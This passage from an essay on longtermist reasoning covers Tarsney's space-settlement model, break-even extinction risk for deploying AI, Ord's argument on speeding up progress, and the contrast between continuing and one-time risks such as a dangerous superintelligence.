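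Settling space changes the result. In Tarsney's main model, people spread in all directions at a constant speed, so the number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time. In a region where stars are evenly distributed, halving k then makes the expected value of the settlements at least 16 times as large. He considers one scenario with 300 million people around each star and another with the equivalent of 10^25 human lives, the figure implied by Bostrom's larger estimate.

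He keeps k constant, although many people expect the danger to fall. The model starts 1,000 years from now, when any time of perils will probably be over. Also, people a century ago could hardly have imagined most of the dangers that worry us now.

Tarsney concludes that the far future usually takes priority for someone who simply maximizes expected value, especially after allowing for uncertainty about k. But he also finds that, on some plausible views, it does so only because of tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Anyone who hesitated to accept a 25% risk of death for a 1% chance of living 1,400 years has at least as much reason to be suspicious of relying on those probabilities.

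### Whether gains last as long as losses

Extinction looks like an exception to this fading, because nothing would bring humanity back. Tarsney acknowledges that another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere, but that would make up for the loss only for someone who also valued that species' future.

However, preventing extinction keeps humanity alive only until the next catastrophe, which is why survival was worth so little at a constant risk of 20% a century. We can be confident that extinction in 2040 would still matter in 2140, but it would matter in a million years only if humanity would otherwise have lasted that long.

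Many of AI's benefits would fade sooner than the harm of extinction, because people might have achieved them without risking extinction. Suppose AI would double welfare, the same AI has a 2% chance each year of arriving safely anyway, and other dangers leave humanity with an expected 10,000 years. Deploying now brings the benefit forward by an average of about 50 years, while in an extinction humanity would lose 10,000 years of doubled welfare. The break-even risk of extinction is 0.25%, compared with 50% if the AI would never come otherwise. A benefit lasts as long as the harm only if people would never have had it otherwise and won't lose it later. A permanent fall in the yearly risk of extinction might meet both conditions, but a medicine that somebody else would have discovered in 2060 does not.

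In an essay on advancing progress, published by Forethought, Ord examines whether the benefit of an earlier gain lasts. If humanity will end on a fixed date, perhaps when the Sun burns out, moving all progress forward by ten years replaces ten years at today's quality of life with ten more at the final quality. If progress also brings the end ten years nearer, people lose ten years at today's quality and gain nothing in return. Ord puts nuclear war and running out of resources in this second group.

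If the final quality is twice today's, the gain from speeding up when the end date is fixed equals the loss when progress brings the end nearer, so speeding up is worthwhile only if the fixed date is more likely than not. If the final quality is ten times today's, the gain is nine times the loss, and speeding up is worthwhile unless the chance that progress brings the end nearer is above 90%. A trustee who expects an excellent future can therefore accept considerable doubt about whether progress will bring the end nearer. But the gain is only ten years' worth of improvement, so even a small rise in the chance of extinction could cancel it.

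Ord observes that pure time preference hides the problem by giving almost no weight to the years lost at the end. The case for progress would then be about "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". He also doubts that progress can make up for those lost years by protecting people from natural disasters, since these pose so little risk of extinction. He doesn't conclude that progress is bad, and he is open to speeding up only some kinds of it, such as better institutions.

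Ord's second case conflicts less than it seems to with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's finding that faster progress tends to make humanity safer, because the two concern different kinds of risk. In Ord's example, a technology kills everyone soon after its discovery, so moving faster only brings the date nearer, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model concerns a continuing risk. Terrorists with engineered pathogens pose a continuing risk, and safe AI that arrived sooner might shorten it. Launching a superintelligence that could kill everyone is a one-time risk. Launching it sooner doesn't reduce that risk, and increases it if researchers lose time they needed to make the system safe.
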